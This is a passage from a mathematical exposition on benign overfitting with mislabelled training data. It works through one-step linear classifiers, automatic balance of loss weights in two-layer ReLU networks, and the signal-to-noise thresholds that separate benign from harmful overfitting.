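A training example differs from a new one because its own noise patch is part of $w$. The share is only $1/n$, but a noise patch has a squared length of about $\sigma^2 d$, so this overlap changes the example's score by about $\sigma^2 d/n$ in the direction of its observed label. For a mislabelled example that is the wrong direction, and its margin by the true label is about

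$$(1-2q)\|\mu\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

give or take $\sigma\|w\|$. For a clean example the second term has a plus sign. The model therefore tends to predict the true class of its mislabelled examples once $(1-2q)\|\mu\|^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2 d/n$. In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, the condition is $n(1-2q)\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 > 1$.

In the example, $\sigma^2 d/n$ is 100. At $\|\mu\| = 5$ the margin is about $20 - 100 = -80$, with a typical deviation of 11, so after a single step the model gives all ten mislabelled examples their wrong labels. It misclassifies only 3% of new examples, so this is benign overfitting. At $\|\mu\| = 15$ the margin is about $180 - 100 = 80$, with a typical deviation of 16, and the model assigns all ten to their true class. The outcome changes at $\|\mu\| \approx 11$.

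| Signal length $\|\mu\|$ | Chance of wrong sign | Clean test error | Mislabelled training examples predicted as their true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 50% | none |
| 1 | negligible | 47% | none |
| 3 | negligible | 24% | none |
| 5 | negligible | 3% | none |
| 10 | negligible | near 0 | about 6% |
| 15 | negligible | near 0 | all |

At equality, the three conditions give signal lengths of about 0.125 to get the sign right, 3.5 to predict usefully and 11.2 to avoid memorising the wrong labels. The last two always differ by a factor of $(d/n)^{1/4}$, which is about 3.2 here. One step can therefore both memorise wrong labels and predict well only when there are more dimensions than examples, and the range of signal lengths where this happens widens slowly as the dimension grows.

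### Trained classifiers that behave like the average

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) used the same average in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* to explain how a classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well. In their sketch, with $\sigma = 1$ and a constant flip rate below one quarter, $\|\mu\|^2$ must be well above $\sqrt{d/n}$ for good predictions and well below $d/n$ for the classifier to fit the wrong labels. In the worked example, these bounds correspond to $\|\mu\|$ values of 3.2 and 10, close to the values above.

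They also proved that the average remains a good guide after training has finished. Gradient descent on logistic loss gradually turns a linear model towards the max-margin classifier, which separates the observed labels by the widest gap. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, this classifier is a weighted sum of the vectors $\tilde y_i x_i$ with almost equal weights, and its overfitting is benign even at flip rates as high as 49%. Two-layer leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons shrink negative inputs instead of replacing them by zero, learn a decision boundary of the same form, but with less equal weights and a lower tolerance for flips. The theorems require $d$ to exceed $n^2$ by at least a logarithmic factor, so they don't quite cover the worked example, where $d = n^2$.

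One might suspect that a single step is simply too crude, and that more training would rescue the cases with 24% or 47% error. For this kind of data there isn't much to rescue. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, showed that averaging is the optimal method for equally common Gaussian classes with correct labels. Wang and Thrampoulidis compared it with ridge regression, also on correct labels. When the noise has roughly the same size in every direction, their error bound improves steadily as the penalty grows, and in the limit it matches the bound for the average. (If one direction is much noisier than the rest, this can fail, and a model with no penalty can do better.)

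In their simulations with 100 correctly labelled examples, the logarithm of the test error is roughly proportional to $\|\mu\|^4$ at high dimension and to $\|\mu\|^2$ at lower dimension. The formula for $e$ also predicts the lower-dimension result, because the signal part then makes up most of $w$ and the error approaches its best possible value, $\Phi(-\|\mu\|/\sigma)$.

Wang and Thrampoulidis proved that, with flipped labels, the max-margin classifier's noisy test error exceeds the flip rate by at most a term that shrinks exponentially in $n\|\mu\|^4/d$. Kou and colleagues found the same fourth-power scale for the two-patch network. Wang and Thrampoulidis's theorem for flipped labels also requires $d$ to be larger than a constant times $n\|\mu\|^2$, which they don't need when all labels are correct. Up to constants, this is the condition for memorising wrong labels in one step. Hashimoto,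 Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, point out that earlier results on mixtures with flipped labels cover only this weak-signal range.

Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, builds on their work and gives a bound that shows the role of the flip rate. For noise of equal size in every direction, with $\sigma = 1$, the excess of the noisy test error over $p$ is at most a constant times

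$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2}\left(\frac{p\,n}{d} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{d}{n\|\mu\|^4}\right).$$

The last term multiplied by the factor in front is the reciprocal of the quantity that had to be well above 1 for useful predictions. The bound is looser than the Gaussian formula because it also covers noise with much heavier tails. It needs far more dimensions, at least on the order of $n^3$. Kondo notes that the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

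*Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2023) reaches a stronger-sounding conclusion, that a large enough ridge penalty can cancel out any fraction of wrong labels below one half. This is possible because the distance between the class centres in the paper's data grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions the signal is always far stronger than useful predictions require, and a large penalty makes the solution behave like the average. No penalty could achieve this if the signal were weak.

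All these formulas weight examples equally, which is exact only for the first step. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) studied a similar linear model with little input noise. They proved that the loss weights stay similar enough for a while that the model gets better at predicting the true classes of mislabelled examples, before it eventually memorises their labels. In the worked example with $\|\mu\| = 15$ and a learning rate of 0.02, however, the balance shifts quickly. The first step gives clean examples a margin of about 2.8 and mislabelled ones about $-0.8$, so their loss weights become 0.06 and 0.69. In the second step, the ten mislabelled examples together outweigh the ninety clean ones, and the signal part of $w$ shrinks by about 4%.

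## Why the mislabelled minority does not reverse the signal later in training

In the example with $\|\mu\| = 15$, ten wrong labels outweighed ninety right ones in the second step. Any network that learns the true rule faces a similar risk, because the clean examples contribute less to the gradient as the network fits them better, while the mislabelled examples may go on contributing at nearly full strength. If this lasted long enough, the mislabelled minority might make the network unlearn the true signal and then learn its negation.

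Two mechanisms keep the mislabelled examples from reversing the signal. If the inputs contain plenty of noise, the network memorises the wrong labels, and the loss weights of the mislabelled examples shrink along with those of the clean ones. If there is nothing to memorise, the mislabelled examples keep their large loss weights, but they only limit how large the signal grows.

### The update rule for the signal coefficient

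In one step of gradient descent, as Kou and colleagues derive, a neuron's signal coefficient changes as follows:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} |\ell'_i|\,a_i \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{mislabelled}} |\ell'_i|\,a_i\Big].$$

As before, $a_i$ indicates whether the neuron is active on the signal patch of example $i$. If no labels are flipped, the second sum is empty, so $\gamma$ can never fall. Otherwise, the sign of the bracket depends on the loss weights.

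A neuron with $w\cdot\mu > 0$ is active only on the signal patches of true positives, and a neuron with $w\cdot\mu < 0$ only on those of true negatives. Each neuron therefore compares the clean examples of one true class with the mislabelled examples of the same class. Suppose a fraction $q$ of that class is mislabelled, and write $a$ for the average loss weight of its clean examples and $b$ for that of its mislabelled ones. Then $\gamma$ rises exactly when

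$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, a mislabelled example can have up to nine times the loss weight of a clean one before the signal starts to shrink. With 30% wrong, the limit is 2.3, and with 45% wrong, it is 1.2. In the example with $\|\mu\| = 15$, this ratio was about 12 after the first step, so the signal shrank in the second step.

### Automatic balance

Kou and colleagues proved that in their setting the ratio stays bounded throughout training, by an argument they call "automatic balance of coefficient updates". It runs as follows:

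1. In many dimensions the noise patches are almost perpendicular, so memorising one example barely changes the network's output on the others.
2. The network fits each example mainly through that example's own noise. In one step, an active neuron's memorisation coefficient can grow by about $\eta\sigma^2 d/(nm)$, and its signal coefficient by at most $\eta\|\mu\|^2/m$. The second number divided by the first is $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, which the theorem requires to be small.
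3. An example that falls behind has a smaller margin, and so a larger loss weight. Its memorisation coefficient then grows faster than the others, and it catches up.
4. The loss weights of any two examples therefore stay within a constant factor $C$ of each other, whether their labels are right or wrong.
5. If the mislabelled examples are few enough for that $C$, the clean sum exceeds the mislabelled sum at every step, and $\gamma$ keeps rising.

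The first two points are assumptions that the data is high-dimensional and that the signal is weak relative to the noise. The third is a property of the logistic loss, and a short calculation shows how strong its effect is. Suppose training takes very small steps and the network fits an example only through that example's noise. The example's margin $z$ then grows at a rate $c/(1+e^z)$, where $c$ depends on the length of the noise patch and on how many neurons respond to it, so at time $t$ the margin satisfies $z + e^z = ct + \text{constant}$.

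If two examples have the same $c$ and their margins start at 0 and 1, the smaller margin has reached 4.98 by the time the larger reaches 5. If one example has twice the $c$ of the other, its lead levels off at $\log 2$, or about 0.7, because late in training each margin is close to $\log(ct)$. Differences in speed therefore lead to bounded differences in margin.

### The two-case proof

The formal statement covers any two training examples $i$ and $k$ and any number of steps up to a very large limit. There is a constant $K$ such that

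$$\tilde y_i f(x_i) - \tilde y_k f(x_k) \le K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|\ell'_i|}{|\ell'_k|} \le C = e^{K}.$$

The second inequality follows from the first because the ratio of two loss weights is at most the exponential of the gap between the margins.

Kou and colleagues bound the gap between two examples' margins by comparing their memorisation coefficients. Let $P_i$ be the memorisation coefficient of example $i$, averaged over the neurons of its observed class. The difference between two margins is within 1.75 of the difference between the two values of $P$, because the signal and the neurons of the other class contribute little. So they only need to prove that $P_i - P_k$ never exceeds a constant $\kappa$. The published proof uses $\kappa = 3.25$, which gives $K = 5$ and $C = e^5 \approx 148$.

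One step changes $P_i - P_k$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{nm}\Big(\alpha_i\,|\ell'_i|\,\|\xi_i\|^2 - \alpha_k\,|\ell'_k|\,\|\xi_k\|^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of neurons of the observed class that are active on $\xi_i$. All memorisation coefficients start at zero, so the difference does too. From then on there are two cases:

- **The difference is at most $0.9\kappa$, about 2.9.** The learning rate is small enough that one step adds no more than $0.1\kappa$, so the difference stays within $\kappa$.
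- **The difference is above $0.9\kappa$.** The margin of example $i$ is then ahead by at least 1.17, so its loss weight is smaller. More neurons may be active on $\xi_i$ than on $\xi_k$, but at most 2.5 times as many, because every noise patch activates at least 40% of the neurons of its observed class. The noise patches have almost the same length. The smaller loss weight outweighs the extra neurons, so example $k$ gains more in this step and the difference shrinks.

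(The published proof takes the ratio of loss weights in the second case to be at most $e^{-1.17}$, or 0.31. That is slightly too low when the margins are near zero, where the ratio can be almost one half. Taking $\kappa = 5$ repairs this step, and the theorem needs only some constant.)

The 40% figure must be justified separately because a ReLU neuron that becomes inactive on a noise patch stops learning from it. At the start, about half of the neurons respond to any given patch. Example $i$ then pushes its active neurons further towards $\xi_i$, while the other examples can push them away through the small overlaps between patches. If the loss weights are balanced and $d$ is large compared with $n^2$, the example's own push is stronger, so a neuron that was active at the start stays active. The proof establishes both claims together by induction, since loss weights that are balanced up to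 one step keep the neurons active, which keeps the weights balanced at the next step.

Once the loss weights are balanced, the update rule gives the sign of $\gamma$. In the worst case every mislabelled example has $C$ times the loss weight of every clean one, and the clean sum is still larger if

$$q < \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

Under these conditions $\gamma$ rises at every step in every neuron. Whether it grows large enough for good predictions depends on the fourth-power threshold from the first-step calculation.

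### From linear classifiers to ReLU networks

The method of bounding loss ratios comes from Chatterji and Long's *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (2020). They wanted to know why a linear classifier that fits every wrong label can still predict well, and they raised the same concern that mislabelled examples might have an outsized effect late in training.

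Chatterji and Long's proof uses the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, for which the loss equals the loss weight. If all the training inputs were perpendicular and equally long, every loss would fall at the same rate, and the ratio between any two losses would stay at 1. Real inputs in high dimension come close to this, and Chatterji and Long showed that the ratio then stays below a constant. Their proof shows that a moderate ratio cannot grow much in one small step and that a large ratio cannot grow at all.

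The signal part of their proof splits the gradient into contributions from clean and mislabelled examples, as the update rule for $\gamma$ does. Each clean example adds at least $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$ times its loss to the growth of $w\cdot\mu$, and each mislabelled one subtracts at most $\tfrac32\|\mu\|^2$ times its loss. (The factors aren't exactly 1 because each example's noise overlaps slightly with $\mu$.) If the mislabelled examples account for at most a quarter of the total loss, $w\cdot\mu$ must grow. This argument depends on how many labels are wrong, not which ones, so the theorem holds even if an adversary concentrates the errors on particular kinds of input.

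Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant dimensions to slack variables, which absorb constraint violations in an optimisation problem. These dimensions let the classifier fit a wrong label with little harm to its predictions on new examples, but too many of them obscure the signal. Their simulations with 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped show both effects. The inputs had 50 informative attributes and a varying number of irrelevant ones. When each informative attribute agreed with the true class 70% or 80% of the time, test error first fell as the total number of attributes rose above 100 and then slowly increased, while training error stayed at zero.

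*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* extended the method to two-layer networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU. A leaky neuron responds at least weakly to every input, so every example keeps some influence on it, and the gradients of different examples stay almost perpendicular, like the inputs. After the first step of gradient descent, the network already gives every training example its observed label, even when that label is wrong. An ordinary ReLU has a kink at zero and can switch off completely, so the smoothness argument doesn't apply to it. Kou and colleagues therefore had to follow the memorisation coefficients directly and show that enough neurons stay active.

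The later max-margin analysis by Frei and colleagues, described earlier, needs neither loss ratios nor the smoothing.

### The condition is much stricter than necessary

Taken literally, the constants in the ReLU proof require very few wrong labels and a very large dataset. With $C \approx 148$, balance alone guarantees a growing signal only if fewer than 0.7% of the labels are wrong. To allow for chance variation in the number of flips, Kou and colleagues assume that the flip probability $p$ is below $1/[2(1+C)]$, or about 0.33%, and that the number of examples $n$ is at least $8(1+C)^2\log(8/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. For $\delta = 0.01$, $n$ must be at least about 1.2 million, and the dimension must exceed $n^2$, which is more than a trillion. The theorem establishes that the mechanism exists, but its constants are of little use for predicting when the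 mechanism stops working.

A simulation by Kou and colleagues shows that the network can learn the true signal with far more wrong labels than the worst-case condition allows. In the 20-example setting described earlier, with a flip rate of 10%, their plot shows that the gap between the largest and smallest training margins stayed below 6 over 100 steps. A gap of 6 allows loss weights to differ by a factor of up to $e^6 \approx 403$, for which the condition would require fewer than about 0.25% wrong labels. The actual flip rate was forty times higher. The run also violated the theorem's other assumptions, because $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 5, which is not small, and $d$ was below $n^2$.

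Much of the slack in the condition $q < 1/(1+C)$ comes from $C$, which compares the two most extreme examples in the training set. The condition covers the worst case, in which every mislabelled example has the smallest margin and every clean example the largest. The update depends only on sums over the examples, so two examples with very different margins have little effect if the rest have similar margins. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the signal keeps growing as long as the average loss weight of the mislabelled examples is less than 9 times that of the clean ones. If the margins are well above zero and similar within each group, this corresponds to a margin gap of less than about 2.2 between the groups.

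Balance is therefore sufficient for the signal to grow, but a network can be quite unbalanced and still learn the right direction. The next case removes balance altogether.

### Training without input noise

Suppose the inputs have no noise patch, so every example is $\mu$ or $-\mu$. A mislabelled cat then has the same input as a correctly labelled one, and no network can fit both labels. The mislabelled examples keep a high loss no matter how long training runs. This seems to be the worst case for the true signal.

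Let $u = y f(x)$ be the network's margin by the true label, and suppose it is the same for both classes. With a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong, the average logistic loss is

$$(1-p)\log(1+e^{-u}) + p\log(1+e^{u}).$$

Its slope is $\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} - (1-p)$, which is zero at

$$u = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The log-odds that a label is correct, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, are about 2.2 for a flip rate of $p = 0.1$, 0.85 for $p = 0.3$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.4$. They are positive for every flip rate below one half, so the network learns the true signal and classifies every new example correctly.

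At a margin of 2.2, a clean example has a loss weight of 0.1 and a mislabelled one 0.9. The ratio is exactly 9, the limit from the update rule, so the two sums cancel and training stops. The mislabelled minority can't reverse the sign of the output, because its loss weights are large only when the network already predicts the true class. If $u$ fell towards zero, the loss weights of the clean examples would rise and those of the mislabelled ones would fall. At $u = 0$ all the weights would be one half, and the clean examples would determine the direction of the update because there are more of them. With small steps, $u$ therefore rises from zero to 2.2 and stays there. If a large step carries it too far, the next ones bring it back down.

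The calculation relies on both classes having the same flip rate. A ReLU network can give $\mu$ and $-\mu$ unrelated outputs, so the margin for each class settles at its own value. In the screening example, where 60% of sick patients are mislabelled, the margin for sick patients would settle at $\log(0.4/0.6)$, about $-0.4$. The network would classify them as healthy, which is the threshold failure described earlier.

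### Between full memorisation and none

The two mechanisms are the ends of a range, and a simplified linear model shows the cases between them. In this model, $f(x) = w\cdot x$ starts at zero, the noise patches have equal lengths and are exactly perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$, and gradient descent takes very small steps. All clean examples then share a memorisation coefficient $\rho_c$ and have margin $\rho_c + \gamma$. All mislabelled examples share another coefficient, $\rho_m$, and have margin $\rho_m - \gamma$.

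Write $s = n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ for the speed of signal learning relative to memorisation. In suitable units of time, $\rho_c$ grows at rate $a$, $\rho_m$ at rate $b$, and $\gamma$ at rate $s\,[(1-p)a - pb]$. Late in training the two margins grow at the same speed, and equating their rates gives

$$\frac{b}{a} \to \frac{1 + 2s(1-p)}{1 + 2sp}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ the long-run ratios are as follows:

| $s = n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Loss weight of a mislabelled example relative to a clean one |
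|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 8.6 |
| no input noise | 9 |

A weak signal leaves the loss weights almost equal, as in the theorem of Kou and colleagues. For each unit of memorisation, $\gamma$ then grows by about $(1-2p)s$, where $1-2p$ is the same factor as in the first step. This fits their result that $\gamma$ stays roughly proportional to $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the sum of the memorisation coefficients. With a stronger signal, the ratio of the loss weights moves towards 9 but never reaches it, so $\gamma$ keeps growing, though more slowly relative to memorisation.

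In this model $\gamma$ never falls during training, for any signal strength and any flip rate below one half. Before it could fall, it would have to stop growing, which would happen when $b/a$ equals $(1-p)/p$. At that moment only memorisation changes the margins, and a short calculation shows that it lowers $b/a$ whenever $a + b < 1$. This condition holds because $a + b$ would equal 1 if the network had learned only the signal, and any memorisation reduces both loss weights. The ratio therefore falls back below $(1-p)/p$, and $\gamma$ keeps growing.

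The step size therefore caused the signal to shrink at $\|\mu\| = 15$. With $s = 2.25$, the long-run ratio is only about 3.5, but the large first step pushed the ratio to 12 before the network could memorise enough of the wrong labels. Small steps would have avoided the drop. The model leaves out the overlaps between noise patches and the switching of ReLU neurons, which can matter more when the signal is strong because the two sums then nearly cancel.

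## Weak signals: memorised noise instead of the flipped signal

A signal coefficient that rises at every step can still end up too small to matter. While $\gamma$ grows, the network also memorises $n$ noise patches, and on a new example each of them adds a little random response. Kou and colleagues worked out when the signal outweighs these responses. The answer depends on one ratio,

$$R = \frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}.$$

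Apart from a factor for the flips, the same ratio decided whether one step of a linear model predicts usefully.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers the two-patch model, a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ neurons per class, and gradient descent on logistic loss. Up to constants and logarithms, it requires the following:

- The dimension $d$ exceeds both $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$.
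- The sample size $n$ and the width $m$ each exceed the logarithm of the other.
- The squared signal length $\|\mu\|^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2\log(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability.
- The flip rate $p$ is below a small constant.
- The starting weights and the learning rate are small.

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss falls below any chosen positive number. There are also constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ such that

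$$\text{noisy test error} \le p + e^{-R/C_2} \ \text{ if } R \ge C_1, \qquad \text{noisy test error} \ge p + 0.1 \ \text{ if } R \le C_3.$$

The first case is benign overfitting and the second is harmful overfitting. The training loss goes to zero in both. Once the average loss is below $1/(4n)$, the network must fit every label, including the wrong ones, because a single misfitted example would add at least $(\log 2)/n \approx 0.69/n$. Further training doesn't move a network from one case to the other, since both bounds hold up to a very large number of steps.

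### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

The condition for automatic balance involved $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = n\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma^2 d)$, which is a different quantity from $R$. The two are related by

$$R = \frac{d}{n}\left(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\right)^2 .$$

The ratio $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ compares signal with memorised noise on a training example, where the example's own noise patch produces a large response. $R$ makes the same comparison on a new example, where the memorised patches contribute only through small accidental overlaps. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, the signal can be weaker than the memorised noise on training examples but stronger than it on new ones. The overfitting is then benign, as in the one-step linear model.

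Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem covers signal lengths from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. The threshold $R = 1$ is within this range, at length $\sigma(d/n)^{1/4}$. With $n = 100$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the range is 1 to 10 and the threshold is 3.2. A signal of length 5 is therefore in the range but above the threshold, with $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.25$ and $R = 6.25$.

### Why signal and memorisation grow in proportion

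The proof compares how much one training step increases a neuron's signal coefficient $\gamma$ and its total memorisation, which is the sum of its positive coefficients $\rho_i$. The signal coefficient grows by roughly $\eta\|\mu\|^2/m$ times a typical loss weight, and total memorisation grows by roughly $\eta\sigma^2 d/m$ times a typical loss weight. Automatic balance keeps all loss weights within a constant factor $C$ of each other, so the ratio of the first gain to the second is $\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma^2 d) = \mathrm{SNR}^2$, up to a constant factor.

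Two further facts keep the comparison within fixed limits. At least an eighth of the training examples carry the neuron's class as their observed label and activate it from the start, so memorisation never stalls. If flips are rare enough, the clean examples also push on $\gamma$ at least twice as hard as the mislabelled ones, so the signal keeps at least half of what the clean examples contribute. Every step then adds signal and memorisation in a ratio between $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(9C)$ and $16C\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, and so the totals stay within the same limits. (With the proof's value of $C \approx 148$, the limits are a factor of about three million apart. "Of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$" is a statement about scaling and gives no usable estimate of $\gamma$.)

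### The upper bound on test error

After the early part of training, a neuron's memorisation coefficients sum to order $n$, so $\gamma$ is of order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. On a new example with true label $y$, each neuron of class $y$ responds to the signal patch with about $\gamma$, and the neurons of the other class don't respond to it. The network can therefore be wrong only if the other class's neurons respond strongly enough to the example's noise patch.

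A neuron that has memorised about $n$ nearly perpendicular patches, each with a coefficient of order 1, has a weight vector of length about $\sqrt n/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. Its inner product with a fresh noise patch is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times that length, or $\sqrt{n/d}$. Dividing the signal by this noise gives

$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}{\sqrt{n/d}} = \sqrt{R}.$$

The bound has this form because the chance that a Gaussian variable lands at least $\sqrt R$ standard deviations from its mean shrinks like $e^{-R/2}$. Longer training increases both the signal and the noise response but leaves their ratio about the same.

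### The pigeonhole argument for the lower bound

Showing that the network fails when $R$ is small takes more work, because the noise responses of the two classes might cancel. Let $g(\xi)$ be the total response of the $+1$ neurons to a noise patch minus that of the $-1$ neurons. Let $G$ be the sum of the signal coefficients over the neurons of one class, taking the class for which it is larger. The argument has four steps:

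1. If $|g(\xi)|$ exceeds $cG$, for a suitable constant $c$, the noise outweighs the signal. It then causes an error for one of the two possible true labels. The label is a fair coin, so the clean test error is at least half the probability $P$ that $|g(\xi)| \ge cG$.
2. Suppose that $G$ belongs to class $+1$. Let $v$ be the sum of all training noise patches with observed label $+1$, multiplied by a constant times $\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The $+1$ neurons have memorised these patches, so adding $v$ to a noise patch tends to raise their response. For every $\xi$,
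$$g(\xi+v) - g(\xi) + g(-\xi+v) - g(-\xi) \ge 4cG.$$
3. Four numbers cannot add up to $4cG$ if each is smaller than $cG$. At least one of the patches $\xi$, $-\xi$, $\xi+v$ and $-\xi+v$ must therefore produce a response of size $cG$ or more.
4. The patches $\xi$ and $-\xi$ are equally likely, and a shift by $v$ changes any probability by at most $\|v\|/(2\sigma)$. If $v$ is no longer than $0.06\sigma$, this is at most 0.03. The four probabilities are then almost equal and add up to at least 1, which makes $P$ at least 0.22.

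The clean test error is therefore at least 0.11, and the noisy error exceeds $p + 0.1$ as long as $p$ is below about 4.5%.

The length of $v$ is a constant times $\sigma\sqrt R$, so the last step works only when $R$ is small. Even if that constant were 1, $R$ could be no larger than 0.0036. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same scaling, but between $C_3$ and $C_1$ there is a wide range of $R$ where the theorem gives no answer. (The paper calls $C_3$ large in places, but the argument needs it to be small.)

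### A correct signal under too much noise

The proof that $\gamma$ rises does not use $R$. Under the theorem's conditions, every neuron's signal coefficient is positive and growing both above and below the threshold. A network below the threshold has therefore moved towards $\mu$ rather than $-\mu$, but not far enough for the signal to outweigh the noise it has memorised.

The same proof implies that this failing network would classify every new example correctly if someone replaced the noise patch with zeros, because only the response to the signal patch would remain, and that response has the right sign for both classes. A network that had learned the flipped signal would get all of these inputs wrong.

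With the noise patch in place, the clean test error still cannot exceed 50%, because each patch $\xi$ adds the same amount $g(\xi)$ to the output whatever the true label is. A positive $g(\xi)$ can cause errors only on negative examples, and a negative $g(\xi)$ only on positive ones, so each patch can cause errors in at most one of the two equally common classes. Below the threshold, the clean test error lies between 11% and 50%.

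By the swap symmetry, when the flip rate is close to 1, the network moves towards $-\mu$ for every signal strength the theorem allows. Its clean error is close to 100% when $R$ is large and between 50% and 89% when $R$ is small.

A lack of information in the inputs does not explain the failure below the threshold either. In the linear example with $n = 100$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a signal of length 3 led to a 24% error after one step, but a classifier that knew $\mu$ would have an error of only 0.13%.

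### Very weak signals and higher flip rates

The theorem excludes signals shorter than about $\sigma$. For these signals, a positive $\gamma$ no longer guarantees that a neuron points towards $\mu$, because the memorised patches are not exactly perpendicular to the signal. They add a random amount to the inner product of the neuron's weights with $\mu$, typically about $\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|/(\sigma d)$, while $\gamma$ is about $n\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma^2 d)$. The random amount is typically larger than $\gamma$ when $\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|$ is below $\sigma$, and the sign of a single linear step becomes unreliable at the same point.

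Kou and colleagues need a signal about $\sqrt n$ times longer than this rough estimate suggests, because they allow for the worst case, in which all the accidental overlaps point the same way. For signal lengths between $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and $\sigma$, the direction is probably right, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

The very weak range is better understood for linear models. In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) found three ranges of signal strength for ridge regression on correct labels. For the weakest signals, the learned direction has a negative inner product with $\mu$ almost half of the time, and accuracy is close to chance. For somewhat stronger signals, the inner product is reliably positive and the classifier begins to work, though noise still makes up most of the weight vector. For the strongest signals,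 the signal dominates both the inner product and the weight vector. Since no labels are wrong in this analysis, the negative inner products at the weak end come from chance in the sampling, not from mislabelled examples teaching the model $-\mu$.

The theorem also doesn't apply to flip rates $p$ between a very small limit and one half, because automatic balance guarantees a rising $\gamma$ only below that limit. Simulations in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) covered flip rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%. The boundary of benign overfitting agreed with the paper's derivation, where it depends on the SNR and the sample size but not on the flip rate.

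That can't hold all the way to an error rate of one half, where the labels carry no information, but it is a fair approximation at lower rates. In the one-step linear formula, going from 0.1% to 20% wrong labels raises the required signal length by a factor of only about 1.3, a change that would not appear in a theory that ignores constants.

### Simulations of the threshold

Kou and colleagues trained networks with 10 neurons per class on 20 examples, with $\sigma = 1$ and a flip rate of 10%. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11, took 100 steps of gradient descent, and measured noisy test error on 1,000 new examples. The training loss ended below 0.01 in every setting. They plotted the test error as a heat map, and a second map shows only whether the error is above or below 0.2, which corresponds to a clean error of 12.5%.

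In the case described earlier, with $\|\mu\| = 5$ and $d = 100$, the noisy test error settled at the best possible value of 0.1. There,

$$R = \frac{20 \times 5^4}{100} = 125.$$

This is far above 1, so the good result is expected, even though the run falls outside the theorem's conditions. Across the grid, $R$ ranges from about 0.02 to 2,900. It equals 1 at a signal length of 1.5 in 100 dimensions and 2.7 in 1,100 dimensions, so most of the grid is on the benign side, where $R$ is above 1.

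All these runs used 20 examples, so they can't show whether the threshold depends on $n$ as predicted. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) varied $n$ on a harder task in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*. They used between 4 and 598 examples in 200 dimensions, again with 10% of the labels flipped, and plotted accuracy with $n$ on one axis and $\sigma^4 d/\|\mu\|^4$ on the other. The lines of equal accuracy were straight, as expected if accuracy depends on $R$. A second set of runs, with 80 examples and between 10 and 406 dimensions, gave the same result.

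### A task that no linear classifier can solve

In the data of Meng and colleagues, the signal patch combines two perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$. It is $\pm(a+b)$ for class $+1$ and $\pm(a-b)$ for class $-1$. This is a version of XOR (exclusive or). Negating an input leaves its class unchanged, so every linear classifier is right exactly half of the time.

It also means that $-\mu$ is no longer the flipped signal. To learn the negation of the rule, the $+1$ neurons would have to turn towards $\pm(a-b)$. Meng and colleagues proved that each $+1$ neuron instead moves further towards $a+b$ or $-(a+b)$, depending on which side it starts, while the $-1$ neurons barely change along this line. This holds whether or not the signal is strong enough for good predictions.

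The threshold is again at $R$ of order 1, with matching upper and lower bounds, provided that the signal patches of the two classes are not too similar. (The cosine of the angle between $a+b$ and $a-b$ must be below one half. The simulations used a cosine of 0.8, so they suggest that the scaling extends further than this theorem does.)

For nearly parallel patches, Meng and colleagues proved a different condition, which does not depend on $n$. It requires $\|\mu\|^4$ to exceed roughly $m^2\sigma^4 d$, by a margin that grows as the patches get closer to parallel. They attribute the missing $n$ to their starting weights, which are larger than the first theorem allows, and a short calculation shows why. These weights have a standard deviation of about $nm/(\sigma d)$, so their response to a fresh noise patch is about $nm/\sqrt d$. The learned signal is about $n\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma^2 d)$. Both are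 proportional to $n$, so it cancels when they are compared. The usual threshold thus depends on small starting weights as well as on the data.

### Linear and leaky ReLU classifiers

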